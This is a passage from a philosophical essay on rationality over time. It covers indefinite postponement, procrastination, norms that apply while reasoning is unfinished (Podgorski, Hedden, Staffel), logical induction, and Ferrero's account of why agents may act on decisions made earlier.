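A more puzzling failure can occur even when no option expires and the agent has plenty of time. In 1983, Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever, unlike ordinary wine, which eventually goes bad (passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). On any given day, waiting another day would be better, so an owner who always takes the better option never drinks the wine.

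The myopic rule for thinking can stop an agent too early because it looks only one step ahead, but an agent who looks one step ahead in this puzzle never stops. The puzzle depends on the owner living forever. Suppose the wine is worth $n$ after $n$ years and the owner has a 5% chance of dying each year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if $0.95(n+1)$ is greater than $n$, which stops being true at 19 years. Discounting future pleasure by 5% a year has the same effect.

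These fixes depend on how fast the wine improves. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) describes a version in which an agent can produce one unit of value now or postpone, then produce two units or postpone again, and so on. These amounts already include any discounting. An agent that always maximises postpones forever and produces nothing.

Satisficing permits the owner to drink a wine worth 20 if that is good enough, but the encyclopedia entry points out that it also permits waiting, because an even better wine will be available tomorrow. The same is true every day. The entry's solution is to evaluate whole strategies, such as "drink in year 20" or "never drink". Never drinking produces nothing, so it isn't good enough. The objection is that if consequences are what matter, it is unclear why the owner should follow a strategy on a day when breaking it would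 have better consequences.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) propose self-binding as a more practical remedy. In their version, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible but will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. If she can bind herself to take the first million and no more, she does well, although a larger number would have been slightly better. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she still has good reason to take the next one. They conclude that an agent who can't bind itself may end up ruined without being irrational. The wine's owner could follow their advice by giving the bottle to a friend with instructions to open it on a fixed date.

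Pollock's later theory doesn't solve the puzzle. In *Against Optimality*, he argues that there is usually no best plan, because an agent can almost always improve a plan by adding steps towards some other goal. The agent should therefore act on the best plan it has found so far and replace it if it finds a better one. Unlike a satisficer, it doesn't settle for an adequate plan. This is good advice for a robot that has to move before it finishes planning, but the owner of the wine would keep postponing the drinking date, because adding a day always improves the plan.

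Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, offers a way to choose a stopping point when every option has a better alternative. The agent sorts the options into a few broad categories, such as "bad", "satisfactory" and "great", and picks one that is clearly in the highest category available. This is more demanding than accepting whatever is good enough, since it rules out a satisfactory option when a great one is available. The method would help the owner pick a date for the friend to open the bottle, but without the friend, the owner could still leave a great wine for another day.

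### Procrastination

People also delay when they know waiting will make them worse off. One cause is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, this bias can reverse a person's preferences as a reward gets close. For example, someone may consistently plan to save for retirement but prefer to spend the money each time a contribution is due. *Getting rational now or later*, a summary of work by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, explains that people procrastinate on tasks that are unpleasant now and beneficial later.

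Suppose a tax return would take ten hours today and one more hour for each day of delay, reaching nineteen at the deadline nine days from now. The taxpayer gives future hours three-quarters of the weight of today's. Tomorrow's eleven hours count as 8.25, so she leaves the return until tomorrow. She makes the same choice each day and ends up working nineteen hours on the last day. If she had decided a week before the first day, when all the hours were in the future, she would have chosen to do the return on the first day.

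Foreseeing the problem can help. Suppose she realises that if she doesn't do the return today, she will put it off for four days and then spend fourteen hours on it to avoid drifting to the deadline. Those fourteen hours count as 10.5 to her now, which is more than the ten hours the return would take today, so she does it today.

She could also precommit by giving her later self a reason to cooperate. The encyclopedia's example is a workplace retirement scheme that a saver joins a month before deductions start, and that penalises withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. Promising a friend can work the same way for someone who hates breaking promises. But such arrangements take time and money to set up, and a binding commitment also stops an agent from responding to news, when the chance to respond may have been a good reason to leave the question open.

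Procrastination can occur without present bias. Someone writing a book can skip any single hour of work and still finish, and she often has something better to do with that hour, but if she skips every such hour, she never finishes. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that she only has to choose the book over the more attractive activity often enough, without following a fixed plan. This gives her more flexibility than a timetable, but it doesn't tell her which hours to work, guidance that could help someone who keeps putting off the book.

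Philosophers also disagree about when such a writer is irrational. Tenenbaum thinks she can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Andreou doubts this, because at a given moment the writer may already be engaged in something longer, such as frittering away her life. Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, objects that procrastination can have purposes of its own, such as giving a writer time to come up with ideas or letting her hold on to the potential of a work in progress instead of facing the finished product. Delay alone is therefore weak evidence of irrationality, and an observer would also need to know what the writer was trying to achieve.

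### Why people put off choices

Experiments suggest that people often defer choices for reasons unrelated to the value of waiting. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine they had just taken a difficult exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer expired the next day, but they could pay a non-refundable $5 to keep it open until the day after that. Of the students told to imagine they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, as did 57% of those told they had failed. When the result would not come out until the day after the offer expired, only 32% bought it and 61% paid to wait. Most students would apparently have bought the holiday whatever the result, so for many of them the information was not worth $5. Tversky and Shafir suggested that people wanted a definite reason for going, and that passing and failing gave them different reasons.

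They also found that people are more likely to delay when they have to choose between good options. When a shop had a one-day sale on a popular Sony CD player, 34% of people said they would wait and learn more. When the shop also offered a better Aiwa player at a higher but still low price, 46% said they would wait. Offering an inferior Aiwa player instead did not increase waiting. Adding a good option should not make waiting more attractive unless people expect to learn something useful about it, and the sale gave them a reason to act quickly. Both experiments used imaginary purchases, which may make waiting seem easier than it is.

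People put off pleasures as well as chores. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, Suzanne Shu and Marissa Sharif found that people save indulgences for a perfect occasion, partly because they fear they will regret using them too soon. People also overestimate the chance that such an occasion will come. In the earlier example, they would be turning down a certain 60 to wait for a 100 that is less likely than they think.

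## What rationality asks while reasoning is unfinished

An agent lacks an answer while it defers a question, and also while it is still working the answer out. Suppose a manager believes that a project will finish by June. At 9:00 she reads a report of twelve delays that together rule June out, but she has to add them up to see this, which takes until 9:20. For those twenty minutes, she has conclusive evidence against something she still believes.

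Many norms that philosophers propose imply that she is irrational for those twenty minutes. These norms, such as the one against inconsistent beliefs, are synchronic, meaning that they govern an agent's state at a single moment. Diachronic norms govern how an agent's states relate across time. The best-known is conditionalization, which requires that once an agent learns E, its credence (degree of confidence) in P equal the credence it previously gave P on the supposition that E was true. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, observes that philosophers who equate rationality with satisfying requirements typically prefer synchronic ones. This approach has difficulty with slow reasoners because they always have some premises they haven't yet worked through.

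### The argument from rational delay

Abelard Podgorski uses the term "rational delay" for the time a rational agent takes to respond to new reasons. Na'aman's *Emotions and Process Rationality* sets out his argument step by step. The argument begins with the norm that if an agent's reasons at a given time favour an attitude, the agent must have that attitude at that time. The manager breaks this norm from nine o'clock until 9:20. Thinking faster would shorten the violation but not remove it, because a response always comes after whatever it responds to. She could comply only if her beliefs changed at the same instant as her reasons, but then the changes would not be responses to those reasons.

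A defender of the norm could say that the manager doesn't have a reason until she is able to act on it, so she never has a reason that she can't yet act on. Na'aman answers that the argument needs only a significant number of cases in which people have a reason before anyone could reasonably expect them to respond. The manager's case seems to be one, since she has read all twelve entries and only has to add them up. So this part of the argument works, although it doesn't rule out every synchronic norm. Podgorski himself accepts that there may be a norm against believing an outright contradiction.

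The obvious fix is to require the attitude at an appropriate later moment, but it is hard to say which moment is appropriate. Suppose three managers read the same report and each is allowed twenty minutes to form the attitude.

| Manager | No allowance | Twenty-minute allowance | Quality of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds steadily and finishes at 9:20 | Violates | Complies | Good |
| Adds steadily, but a fire alarm interrupts her until 10:00 | Violates | Violates | Good |
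| Plays cards until 9:19, then guesses correctly | Violates | Complies | Bad |

A longer allowance would excuse the second manager, but it would also excuse someone who played cards for longer. Tying the allowance to what is psychologically possible doesn't help much either. Podgorski points out that a person knocked unconscious halfway through updating a belief is not irrational, so the allowance would have to vary with every interruption and difference in ability. He thinks a norm with all of this built in might be true but would be uninformative.

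He concludes that the norms of rationality govern processes such as deliberation, and that patterns in an agent's attitudes are by-products of reasoning well. One of his norms is that someone considering whether P is true must take into account only the evidence for and against P, and must end up believing P only if that evidence sufficiently favours it. On this view, a slow update is irrational when something has gone wrong in the reasoning, such as an inappropriate interruption.

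This conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. The example norm applies only to someone who is already considering the question, so the card player does not violate it before 9:19. To criticise her, we need norms about when to start and how much to hurry, and those depend on what else she could do with the time. Na'aman also doubts that process norms can explain every badly timed update. He takes the argument to support the weaker view that some fundamental norms govern processes, which seems right.

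### Time slices

Brian Hedden defends an opposing view, time-slice rationality, on which the attitudes an agent ought to have at one time do not directly depend on its attitudes at other times. He argues that being rational means believing sensibly given your perspective, and that your present perspective consists of your present mental states. He also argues from the case of a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and creates duplicates in two cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original traveller, but we can tell what each should believe from its present evidence without settling that question.

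In *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016), Podgorski grants that an agent's present perspective may determine what it should believe now, but denies that this makes rationality purely synchronic. He compares the mistake to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow can move over an interval even though it doesn't move at any single instant. Likewise, a person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over an interval. Norms of reasoning could work the same way. They also don't require anyone to settle questions of personal identity over time, because they concern how mental states cause one another.

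Podgorski supports this with two odd cases. In the first, your friend Minnie keeps only the promises she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You start forming the belief that she will come, but at the moment you finish, you forget the date. Your evidence now suggests that she won't come. But you would have had to ignore good evidence while reasoning to end up believing that she won't.

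A supporter of time slices can reply that your belief lacks support when you form it, although you reasoned well and nobody should blame you. The second case is harder to answer. Anna gets some evidence, reasons from it and forms a belief. Beth begins the same reasoning, but lightning makes her forget the evidence halfway through. Another bolt puts Carol's brain into the state Anna's was in at the halfway point, and Carol goes on to form the belief. (The names are added here.) Beth's first half and Carol's second half contain the same momentary states as Anna's reasoning, but only Anna formed a belief in response to evidence. Whatever is good about Anna's reasoning therefore depends on the connection between its stages.

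Hedden (2016), in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, finds the cases unconvincing but still replies to the general challenge. He argues that there can be norms for reasoning as long as they derive from synchronic ones, so a pattern of reasoning is rational only in so far as it tends to help the agent satisfy synchronic requirements. On his view, these requirements are ideals that a perfectly rational agent would satisfy without reasoning. Podgorski concedes that rational delay is a weak objection to norms understood this way.

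Hedden's reply gives the right verdicts on the three managers, because adding up the delays tends to produce well-supported beliefs and guessing doesn't. Like bounded optimality, it judges a method by its results. But it leaves open how to compare methods that satisfy the requirements at different times. Suppose an agent has two false beliefs, a minor one that takes five minutes to correct and a serious one that takes an hour. Correcting the minor one first means 70 minutes of error in total (5 plus 65), and correcting the serious one first means 125 (60 plus 65). But if a minute of the serious error does twenty times as much harm as a minute of the minor one, the agent should correct the serious one first. Requirements on single moments don't determine how to weigh these minutes, so Hedden needs a further principle that covers a stretch of time.

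Time-slice rationality also has trouble with people who keep changing their minds. If the evidence leaves two verdicts reasonable, someone who switches between them every hour is reasonable at each moment but seems irrational over the day. Hedden can avoid this by holding that any body of evidence permits only one set of attitudes. That principle is controversial, and Podgorski adds that Hedden would need an account of evidence on which a person's evidence doesn't change whenever their beliefs do.

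Emotions are a harder case for the claim that processes are only means to an end. Na'aman argues that someone who went straight from news of a death to acceptance would not be more rational for having skipped the grief. Someone adding up numbers might gladly skip to the total, so the grief example supports process norms for emotions better than for belief.

### The gap in a partial plan

In *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, Snedegar (2017) argues that Hedden's theory leaves out at least one diachronic norm, which requires agents to fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone with a three o'clock meeting does nothing wrong if she hasn't chosen a route by one o'clock, or by a minute past one. If she never chooses, she has failed as a planner, even though for most of the afternoon you couldn't identify the failure by looking at any single moment.

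Snedegar also explores a synchronic approach. One version would require an agent at every moment to intend to choose in time, and to choose once she believes her last chance has come. She violates this norm if she knowingly lets that chance pass, but not if she loses track of time or leaves the details of ten plans to the same final hour after a free morning. A diachronic norm about how she uses the time available handles these cases better. Hedden could still call that norm derivative, since filling in a plan early is a way of having a coherent plan later. The argument therefore gives a planning agent good reason to follow a diachronic norm, but doesn't prove that the norm is fundamental.

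### Attitudes in the middle of thought

Even if norms govern reasoning processes, an agent partway through one has opinions about possible answers and may have to act on them. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel calls these opinions transitional attitudes and distinguishes them from terminal attitudes, which conclude the agent's reasoning about how its evidence bears on a question. A terminal attitude is usually stable, and the agent can assert it, act on it and use it as a premise in other reasoning. A transitional attitude changes as the reasoning advances, and the agent normally keeps it out of other reasoning.

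Both transitional and terminal attitudes can be credences or suspensions of judgement. Staffel thinks outright belief is suitable only as a terminal attitude, because believing something means treating the question as settled.

In *Pro tem rationality* (2021), Staffel argues that the usual standards of justification suit conclusions but not unfinished reasoning. They ask whether an attitude fits the agent's total evidence, including evidence it hasn't yet examined properly. Pro tem rationality is her alternative for transitional attitudes, and she has since developed the theory into a book. Staffel (2024), in *Suspension in Inquiry*, gives two conditions:

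1. The agent adopts the attitude while using a permissible way of settling the question. Reading horoscopes to find a murderer would not qualify.
2. The attitude is suitably attuned to the evidence the agent has considered so far and to how the agent has considered it.

### What a detective may rely on at noon

Staffel's main example is Detective Fletcher, who is investigating a murder. Manny did it and has framed Fred. After a first look at the evidence, Fletcher is 90% confident that Fred is guilty. When she examines it more carefully, she finds things that don't fit, so her confidence drops to 2% and she believes he is innocent. One clue is a set of cigarette butts of Fred's brand. They have filters, and Fletcher has only seen him smoke filterless ones.

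Suppose she takes her first look at nine o'clock, notices the filters at noon and finishes thinking in the evening. The filters lower her confidence in Fred's guilt to 50%. Her 90% confidence at nine is pro tem rational, even though her total evidence already points the other way. If she were still at 90% after taking in the filters, she would fail the second condition. So an opinion is not pro tem rational just because the person who holds it is still thinking.

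At noon, Fletcher has already concluded, on one smaller question, that Fred probably didn't drop the cigarettes. This conclusion is a terminal attitude, so she can put it in her notes and build on it. She can use her 50% to decide what to examine next, but she shouldn't announce it as her finding or use it to decide whether Fred also committed last month's burglary. If a colleague asks, she can say how things look so far and that she hasn't finished.

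Whether she may act on it depends on what she could do instead. Suppose the loss is 100 for charging an innocent man, 60 for letting a murderer leave the country, and 2 for holding Fred's passport for a day. Suppose also that she will know for certain whether Fred did it once she finishes reasoning. The table lists her expected loss from each choice.

| Fletcher's confidence in Fred's guilt | Charge him now | Let him leave | Hold his passport, then decide |
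|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, reasoning unfinished | 10 | 54 | 2 |
| 50%, reasoning unfinished | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| 90%, reasoning finished and no more evidence to come | 10 | 54 | 12 |

While her reasoning is unfinished, she should hold the passport and keep thinking. Once she has finished, another day of thinking would change nothing, so a credence of 90% is a reason to charge Fred. If she can't hold the passport and his flight is about to leave, she has to rely on her transitional credence, charging him if it is 90% and letting him go if it is 50%.

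Staffel allows that a reasoner can be forced in this way. In another of her examples, a logic student called Una has to say whether a formula is a tautology (true whatever the truth values of its parts). She starts with 50% confidence that it is, and a truth table raises this to 80%. She begins a proof to check, runs out of time and writes "tautology". Her 80% confidence works like the output of an interrupted anytime algorithm.

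An agent can also lose a terminal attitude without learning anything new about the question. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel describes two friends splitting a restaurant bill. Claire correctly works out that each owes $25, but Mallory gets $27. Some philosophers think Claire should stand by her answer because she calculated correctly, and others think she should become less confident in it. On Staffel's view, the disagreement turns her answer back into a transitional attitude, which she can hold with reduced confidence until she redoes the sum.

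### Objections to pro tem rationality

The passport table suggests an objection to the claim that agents need a second type of attitude. Fletcher's two 90% credences lead to different decisions because one may still change and the other won't, and an agent could track this by storing an estimate of how far each credence is likely to change. The objection has some force, and a designer of artificial agents might well prefer that method. But we still need a second standard of justification, because Fletcher's 90% at nine o'clock conflicts with her total evidence no matter how accurately she predicts that it will change.

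People may also escape criticism too easily by claiming that their reasoning is unfinished. Staffel contrasts two detectives. In a second version of Fletcher's case, her evidence already points to the gardener, but she would need another couple of hours of reasoning to see this. DNA results are due the next day, so she stops for the day without a firm opinion. Detective Tupper jumps to a conclusion without appreciating that he has other evidence against it. Neither appreciates what their evidence supports, but only Fletcher's attitude seems justified. Staffel thinks this is because Tupper has concluded his reasoning and Fletcher hasn't.

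Tupper might reply that his belief was only provisional. That would be true only if he treated the question as open, neither asserting his answer nor building on it, and there would then be less to criticise. The more serious problem is that Fletcher could remain in the same position for years. An attitude can fit the work an agent has done even if the agent has done hardly any, and pro tem rationality doesn't require the agent to continue. To account for Fletcher's decision to stop, Staffel relies on Matt McGrath's distinction between being agnostic and putting off judgement. Evidence has to justify being agnostic, but practical reasons, such as the coming DNA results, can justify putting off judgement. An agent also needs practical reasons to decide how long to wait and when to resume.

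A third objection is that the theory doubles the number of standards for judging opinions. A simpler theory would treat each discovery during reasoning as new evidence, so that Fletcher's opinion always fits the evidence she has at that stage. Staffel replies that the simpler theory either leads to a regress or fails to cover all the cases. The regress resembles Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise, in which the tortoise won't draw a conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows, and then demands another premise for the new argument. Similarly, if Fletcher needed extra evidence before she could use the evidence she has, she would need further evidence before she could use the extra evidence, and so on.

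Staffel's two conditions also need other theories to specify what counts as "permissible" and "suitably attuned." In Fletcher's case, the conditions alone don't explain why noticing the filters should lower her confidence to 50% rather than 70%.

### Credences that change through thought alone

Ordinary probability theory can't supply those numbers, because it assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

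I. J. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thinking, without new observations. He applied it to chess, where a player's estimate of the chance of winning changes during analysis although the position on the board stays the same.

For example, about one in 23 numbers near ten billion is prime, so a reasoner might give such a number a 4.3% chance of being prime before doing any work. Each small factor it rules out raises that probability.

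| Work done so far | Probability that the number is prime |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3% |
| Not divisible by 2 | 8.7% |
| Nor by 3 | 13.0% |
| Nor by 5 | 16.3% |
| Nor by 7 | 19.0% |
| Divisible by 11 | 0% |

Suppose a ticket costs 15 and pays 100 if the number is prime. A reasoner should refuse it if it has to choose after ruling out only 2 and 3 as divisors, but buy it if it has time to rule out 5 as well. Dynamic probability therefore gives an agent with a deadline a probability to act on, and Good's type II rationality adds a reason to stop when more work isn't worth the time. But dynamic probability doesn't include a general method for finding the right probability at each stage. The example works because mathematicians know how common primes are, whereas Fletcher has no such statistics for cigarette filters.

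### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a general standard for credences of this kind, using a market as a model:

1. Each day, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved statements.
2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so the price represents the reasoner's credence.
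3. Traders look at the prices so far and buy or sell shares.

Let $D_n$ be the list on day $n$, and $T_i$ a trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the money that changes hands. Let $W$ be any assignment of true and false to statements that $D_n$ does not rule out. The trader's possible net worth, over all days and all such assignments, is the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}.$$

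The trader exploits the reasoner if this set has a lower limit but no upper limit, so that the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if working out its trades for day $n$ takes at most polynomial time in $n$.

For example, suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader will have risked at most $4.50 before then. By day 100, the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner must raise its price.

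The same reasoning explains why a logical inductor's credences settle. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 cents and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, extends the argument to patterns in general. If the prices ignored a pattern that someone could identify efficiently, a trader could exploit it for profit, so the reasoner has to learn it.

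A logical inductor can learn some things long before it can prove them. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes far longer on each new input. After enough experience, the inductor becomes confident by day $n$ that the output for input $n$ will be one of those three numbers, even if running the program would take until much later. It also learns to give about a 10% probability to a remote digit of π being a 7, provided those digits really are hard to predict. And it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Without that trust, an agent would have no reason to put off a question to think about it.

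Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. The standard is diachronic, since it applies to an infinite sequence of credences rather than to those of a single day. Unlike Podgorski's process norms, it does not depend on how the reasoner arrived at its credences. It also sets no deadline, which avoids the problem of choosing a time allowance.

Logical induction is a poor guide for an agent with a deadline. Bad prices on a finite number of days can't give a trader unlimited profits, so a reasoner could price every statement at 50 cents for the first million days and still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not "think about what to think about". If the manager had ten minutes instead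 of twenty, she would do best to add up the longest delays first and stop once the total exceeded the project's spare time. Logical induction doesn't provide this strategy, because it doesn't direct effort towards the claims on which a decision depends.

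## Why act on a decision made earlier

An agent often can't act on a decision straight away. Suppose Ruth spends Sunday afternoon comparing two flats and decides to rent the one by the river. On Wednesday the letting agent phones between two of her meetings and wants an answer within a minute. Ruth remembers what she decided but few of her reasons, and she says she will take the river flat.

This seems sensible, but it is hard to say what the decision contributes. If her reasons still hold on Wednesday, they support renting the flat by themselves and the decision looks redundant, but if they no longer hold, acting on the decision looks irrational. *On the Normativity of Intentions* describes a view that treats intentions as redundant in this way, so that someone who doesn't carry out an intention is to blame only if the balance of reasons favoured the act anyway.

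*How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff 2002) describes a man who decides to mow his lawn, though it isn't worth the effort, and then does. We wouldn't normally call him irrational for going ahead, so his intention seems to have made the mowing rational. But if intentions could do that, people could make any foolish act rational by deciding on it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, a term from Michael Bratman, and count it against any theory that allows it.

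*Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (Ferrero, 2012) presents the problem as a choice between two rules. One requires an agent to keep any intention it has formed, which permits bootstrapping. The other requires an agent to intend whatever it now believes it has adequate grounds to do, which makes the earlier intention irrelevant.

### A division of labour

Luca Ferrero proposes in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010) that a decision divides the work of deliberation between an earlier self and a later one. Ruth had floor plans and a free afternoon on Sunday, but on Wednesday she has only a minute. She can use her memory of the decision as a stand-in for the conclusion she would reach if she could think the matter through now.

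Ferrero explains how the decision guides her with an idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A protected reason has two parts:

- an ordinary reason to do something;
- an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to leave certain other reasons out of account when choosing.

A decision normally provides a maximally protected reason, which excludes every consideration except the decision itself.

Excluding a consideration is different from outweighing it. Suppose Ruth remembers on Wednesday that the other flat is cheaper, which counts 6 points against the river flat. If her decision were an ordinary reason worth 5 points, she would switch. As an exclusionary reason, her decision keeps the rent out of the sum. This makes sense because she already counted the rent on Sunday, along with whatever offset it, and would give it too much weight if she counted it again without remembering the rest.

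Commands and policies can also provide protected reasons, but on different grounds. A legitimate authority's command can bind people who would have chosen otherwise. A policy of never renting a flat without seeing it in daylight may be worth following even when it makes Ruth miss a good flat, because it saves effort and usually leads to the right choice. A decision, by contrast, gives Ruth a valid reason only if it is good evidence of what she would conclude for herself.

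### Four conditions for relying on a decision

Ferrero gives four conditions that must all hold:

1. The earlier self had no disqualifying defect, such as irrationality or weakness of will.
2. Conditions for deliberating were good enough then and have not improved since.
3. The earlier self deliberated from the later self's practical standpoint, meaning the concerns, values and preferences the agent has when it acts.
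4. The agent can reasonably expect to reach the same conclusion if it deliberated now under conditions as good as the earlier ones, without any defect it has at present.

The agent also needs good reason to think its memory or other record of the decision is accurate. The table applies the conditions to Ruth.

| What happened | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| She compared the flats carefully and still wants the same things from a home | None |
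| She chose on Sunday in a panic, after a row with her landlord | First |
| By Wednesday she has a surveyor's report on both flats and a free evening to read it | Second |
| On Sunday she cared most about nightlife, which no longer interests her | Third |
| She changed her mind five times on Sunday, thinking clearly each time, and stopped when she ran out of afternoon | Fourth |

In the first case, she should take the river flat without further thought. In the others, the river flat may still be the better one, but she can't rely on Sunday's decision as evidence of that. In the last case, unlike in the panic, nothing was wrong with her thinking, but she might have chosen the other flat on another afternoon just like it.

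Better conditions for deliberating matter only if they could change the conclusion. If Ruth had all the time she needed on Sunday, a free evening later is no reason for her to start again.

Gaps in the original deliberation don't automatically undermine a decision. Suppose Ruth stopped deliberating on Sunday, knowing she hadn't checked the water pressure, because checking would have taken another visit. She then has what Ferrero calls an end-of-deliberation reason, which protects her decision. It lets her ignore the water pressure on Wednesday too, unless she can now check it easily enough to improve on her earlier deliberation.

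### Why worse conditions strengthen the case

Ferrero's fourth condition is that Ruth would reach the same conclusion as on Sunday if she deliberated on Wednesday under equally good conditions. A simpler version would require her to reach that conclusion as she actually is on Wednesday. But she is hurried and distracted then, so she might well choose the other flat. The simpler version would then rule out relying on Sunday's decision just when she most needs it.

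Some invented figures show why this is the better comparison. Suppose one flat is better for Ruth, an afternoon's thought identifies it 85% of the time, and her mistakes on the two days are independent.

| Chance that Wednesday's thinking is right | Chance that the two conclusions differ | Chance that Sunday's is right when they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18.5% | 23% |
| 85% | 25.5% | 50% |
| 75% | 32.5% | 65% |
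| 60% | 43% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% |

As the agent's thinking on Wednesday gets worse, it reaches a different conclusion from Sunday's more often, but the difference becomes weaker evidence that Sunday's conclusion was wrong. When its thinking is equally reliable on both days, following Sunday's decision is no less accurate than starting again, and it saves the work. The second condition fails only in the top row, where the agent's thinking is more reliable on Wednesday than on Sunday.

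### How the account avoids bootstrapping

In a later paper, Ferrero uses the same comparison to avoid choosing between the two rules. Ferrero's rule requires an agent to keep an intention if it believes that its deliberative resources are scarce, that it remembers the intention correctly, and that the intention is still warranted. The agent judges whether the intention is warranted by asking whether it is now better placed to deliberate, without reconsidering the original reasons. Ferrero argues that the earlier intention is therefore not redundant. The intention also doesn't justify itself, because an agent that doubts it is still warranted is free to drop it.

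A decision points to the reasoning behind it. If someone challenges Ruth's choice, "because I decided to" isn't an adequate defense. She has to give her original reasons or show that she can trust the deliberation that produced the decision. This also suggests an answer to the lawn puzzle. If mowing was never worth the effort, deciding to mow didn't make it so. But the man may reasonably have assumed that his decision was sound, in which case he was mistaken in deciding to mow, not in acting on that decision.

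People may still accept their old decisions without question, in which case bootstrapping returns in practice. Ferrero requires them to stay alert to obvious signs that a decision is no longer valid, but accepts that they will miss some. To catch every sign, they would have to recheck constantly, which would undo the division of labour. Only an agent that could deliberate perfectly and instantly would avoid the problem, since it wouldn't need to rely on earlier decisions.

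### Other explanations of a decision's authority

Strategic accounts hold that a decision creates a new incentive to follow through. Ruth might want to keep her reputation for sticking to her plans, or to avoid wasting her preparations. Ferrero objects that such incentives have nothing to do with which flat is better. Like the retirement scheme that penalises a saver for withdrawing, they control a later self who might disagree. They also allow bootstrapping, since the embarrassment of backing out gives Ruth a reason to take the river flat even if she now sees that it is the wrong one.

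Sarah Paul argues that breaking a decision gives people evidence that their decisions don't determine what they do, which makes it harder to use decisions to resist temptation or cooperate with others. Nefsky and Tenenbaum raise a related objection to this view in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*. They reply that someone who decided on a burrito because it would be delicious would then be eating it partly to protect her capacity to make decisions, but people don't usually eat the lunch they planned for that reason.

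Other philosophers start from decisions that break ties. Suppose a driver has promised a friend a lift, has two equally good routes to a party, and picks route B. Ferrero asks why an arbitrary choice should bind the driver later. Until he tells the friend where to wait or reaches the point where the routes divide, he can change his mind without harm. Afterwards he has a reason to stay on B, but only because the friend is waiting there. Tie-breaking also doesn't cover decisions like Ruth's, in which one option is better. Even in a tie, the driver may need to rely on earlier work, since establishing that the routes were equally good may have taken some effort.

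John Broome denies that decisions give reasons. He proposes a normative requirement, a rule of consistency under which Ruth must either carry out her decision or repudiate it. This avoids bootstrapping, because the rule never implies that she ought to rent the flat. But Broome also holds that repudiating a decision involves no irrationality, and Ferrero asks why a decision should then have any authority by default. Broome's explanation is partly causal: people tend to keep their intentions until they carry them out. Ferrero replies that this makes a decision too much like a lit fuse, which goes off later without further judgement. If the requirement instead rests on an inconsistency in Ruth's attitudes, Broome still has to explain what is inconsistent about not doing on Wednesday what she decided on Sunday to do.

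Nefsky and Tenenbaum doubt that requirements of consistency can explain why a person who follows through on a decision is acting freely. They are objecting to a similar proposal from Bratman. Someone might scatter dirty laundry around the house of a meticulous neighbour who is about to clean it, and block the exits so that the neighbour can't get rid of it. The neighbour must then either wash the clothes or give up on cleaning the house. The pressure to wash them comes from an ordinary requirement to take the means to one's ends, yet the neighbour is plainly being manipulated.

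Edward Hinchman's trust-based account is the closest to Ferrero's. Hinchman argues in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2014) that forming an intention makes it rational, in light of your present attitudes, to follow through, even if deliberating again would lead you to drop the intention. Ferrero accepts that Ruth trusts her earlier self, and offers the four conditions to explain what makes that self trustworthy.

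According to Hinchman's *Trust and Will*, you can trust an earlier self without first judging it worthy of trust, as long as you don't judge it unworthy. The difference from Ferrero's view matters most when a record has lost its context. Suppose Ruth finds a note in her own handwriting that says "river flat" and can't remember writing it. On Hinchman's view, she can apparently trust it unless something counts against it, while on Ferrero's she needs some grounds for thinking that she wrote it after adequate thought. Ferrero's view seems safer when a mistake would be serious. For minor decisions, looking for such grounds every time would use up much of the time the notes were meant to save.

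### Is there a puzzle at all?

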